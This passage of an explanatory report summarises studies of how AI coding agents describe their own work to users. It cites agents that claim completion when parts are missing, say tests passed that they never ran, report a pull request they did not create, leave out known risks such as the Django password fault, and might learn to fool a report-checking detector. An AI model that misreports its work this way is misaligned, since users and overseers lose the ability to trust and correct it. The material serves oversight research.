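In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent said that something was complete when a part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result, as in the database repair. In another such case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the service the plugin had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

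Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they miss most of the user's own effort. They include time spent finishing the work, which would have been necessary even if the report had been honest.

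Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The false claims may not explain the whole difference, because broken software annoys users regardless of what the agent reports.

### What a summary has to leave out

A report can be entirely true and still leave the user with little idea of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents' reports leave out, using the April release of SWE-chat, which has 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They used simple rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 to match each claim in an agent's final message to an action in the log. In the 5,115 sessions they could analyse, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

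They also gave the model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The reconstructions scored 0.202 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Omission on this scale isn't dishonest in itself, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims can cover at most about 7% of 59 actions. For example, the method counts "I fixed the login page" as covering one action even if the repair took fifteen.

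The reconstruction score has the same limitation. A reader who correctly infers four of 59 actions and adds no wrong ones would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, which is close to the actual median of 0.143. Both measures therefore mostly reflect how short the reports are. They show that a report can't replace the log for someone retracing the work, but they don't measure whether the missing actions mattered.

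### Missing information that matters

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of information more directly. Their agents worked on 37 standard software problems in four stages: investigating, making a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model wrote questions about facts in the full record, such as what had failed or which assumptions the agent had made. Another copy of the model then tried to answer the questions from the agent's reports alone or from the full record.

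The reader with the full record answered 92.7% of the 4,799 questions correctly, compared with 73.6% for a reader who saw everything that had appeared on the terminal screen and 52.0% for the reader with only the reports. Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, accuracy was 34.8 percentage points lower with the final-stage reports than with the full record.

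One of the problems concerned Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent noticed that its fix could cause an error on sites with certain custom user accounts. Someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get the error instead of being logged out. The agent's reports did not describe this condition. The reader with the full record answered a question about the risk correctly in all three attempts, and the reader with the reports failed in all three.

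Many of the questions concerned details a supervisor might not need, but the gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two language models had both judged relevant to supervision. The questions also somewhat favour the full record, because the model wrote them from that record.

Brevity explains only part of the loss. The share of correct answers rose by about eight points when a model that could see the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length. Two human annotators examined a sample of the facts that readers could not recover, and judged that the report had mentioned more than half of them but with too little detail to answer the question. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by about 19 points, while adding another bare mention did not help.

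The agents could supply most of the missing information when asked. The agent that had done the work answered 93.6% of the same questions correctly. An outside reader with the same record answered 92.7% correctly, so the agent's answers are not evidence of special self-knowledge. They do suggest that an overseer can learn much more by asking follow-up questions, but only about problems the overseer already suspects. Nothing in the Django reports, for example, would have prompted a question about passwords and second devices.

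The study used benchmark tasks with prescribed stages rather than ordinary work for real users. However, it does not depend on SWE-chat, and the gap appeared with three kinds of agent software and two underlying models.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, so a report can be compared with what the agent intended as well as with what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. They then calculated

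divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report, and the vertical bars give the number of steps in a sequence. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Drift is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the agent reports that it did all three planned steps, the report matches the plan completely but matches the log on only two steps out of three, so drift is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

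Agents' reports resembled the plan more than the log in 38.7% of 2,327 sessions. The median drift, or how much more a report resembled the plan than the log, was zero. Drift tended to rise as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to describe improvised work as if it had followed the plan.

Part of the correlation is built into the formulas. Drift can be positive only when the work departs from the plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. But the formulas don't force drift to be positive when the work does depart from the plan, and the correlation remained almost as strong after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, so reports may also have a real tendency to drift toward the plan.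 Even then, a report could list its steps in the planned order and still be right about the result.

Developers were no more likely to change code the agent had written in sessions where the agent departed far from the plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work.

### Accurate reports and successful work

An agent can fail at a job and describe the failure correctly, or do useful work and misdescribe it. The agent that miscounted the to-do list had created the four new items properly. The one that reported "Done" had successfully combined two versions of the code and passed 225 tests, but the result had gone to the wrong place, so the user was still waiting for it.

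For example, suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 jobs but reports success on all 100, while another completes 70 and correctly identifies its 30 failures. The first agent is more competent at the work, but its reports don't help the overseer find the 20 failed jobs. They have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the agent is just as likely to report success after a failure as after a success. With the second agent, the overseer knows exactly which jobs to redo. An overseer who combines competence and accurate reporting in one score could easily choose the wrong agent.

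Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring an agent's reports separately from its work. They suggest comparing three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the work and different scores for reporting. The hedged version matters because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say very little.

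### What checking against the log can repair

Comparing every report with its log by hand would take too long, so developers need software to do it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried using Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the log supported each claim that their matching rules could not classify. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the model had labeled supported and accepted 7 of the 33 that it had labeled unsupported.

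In one session, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but it had only read and searched the test files, not run them. In another, it claimed to have created a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, but it had only looked at the results of earlier checks. Automated verdicts put the share of unsupported claims at 35.3%. The researchers drew no conclusions from these verdicts and treat the figure as a lower bound, because the model that gave them was too lenient.

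Yang and colleagues had much better results with FaithDetector, which uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report together with the earlier conversation and tool records, and looks for the kinds of error found in the challenged claims. In the random sample, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, giving an F1 score of 88.91%. Averaging this with the F1 score for faithful claims, 97.21%, gives a macro-F1 of 93.06%. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 59.71% of them, and its macro-F1 was 80.42%.

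FaithDetector's success shows that automatic checking can work but depends heavily on the instructions. It also depends on the standard of proof. One agent reported that installing some software packages had created a particular file, as the installation normally does. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case its real accuracy would be lower than measured.

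These checks are most useful for claims about actions and quantities. A log can show whether the agent ran the tests, how many files it created and which version it sent to the server. Logs are less conclusive about results. A passed test proves only what the test covered, as the user with the hanging plugin discovered, and checking an explanation of why a program failed may require an experiment that nobody ran. The agent's own choices may also leave the log incomplete, as when it discarded most of the code checker's output.

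Checking the claims in a report does not reveal what the report should have included. Even if every sentence about the Django fix had been true, checking each one would have missed the password problem. Transluce likewise found misleading omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to search the whole transcript for what the report left out. An overseer therefore needs to search the log separately for failures and risks that the report does not mention.

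Correcting a report also doesn't fix the work. The agent that had sent its changes to the wrong place still had to send them to the right one, and a correction can't undo a decision that someone has already made based on a false claim. Checking a report before the user sees it would avoid some of this harm. Training agents to write confessions could help too, but not with faults they haven't noticed, like the one in the database routine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector's verdicts are used as a training reward, agents may learn to write false claims that the detector misses.
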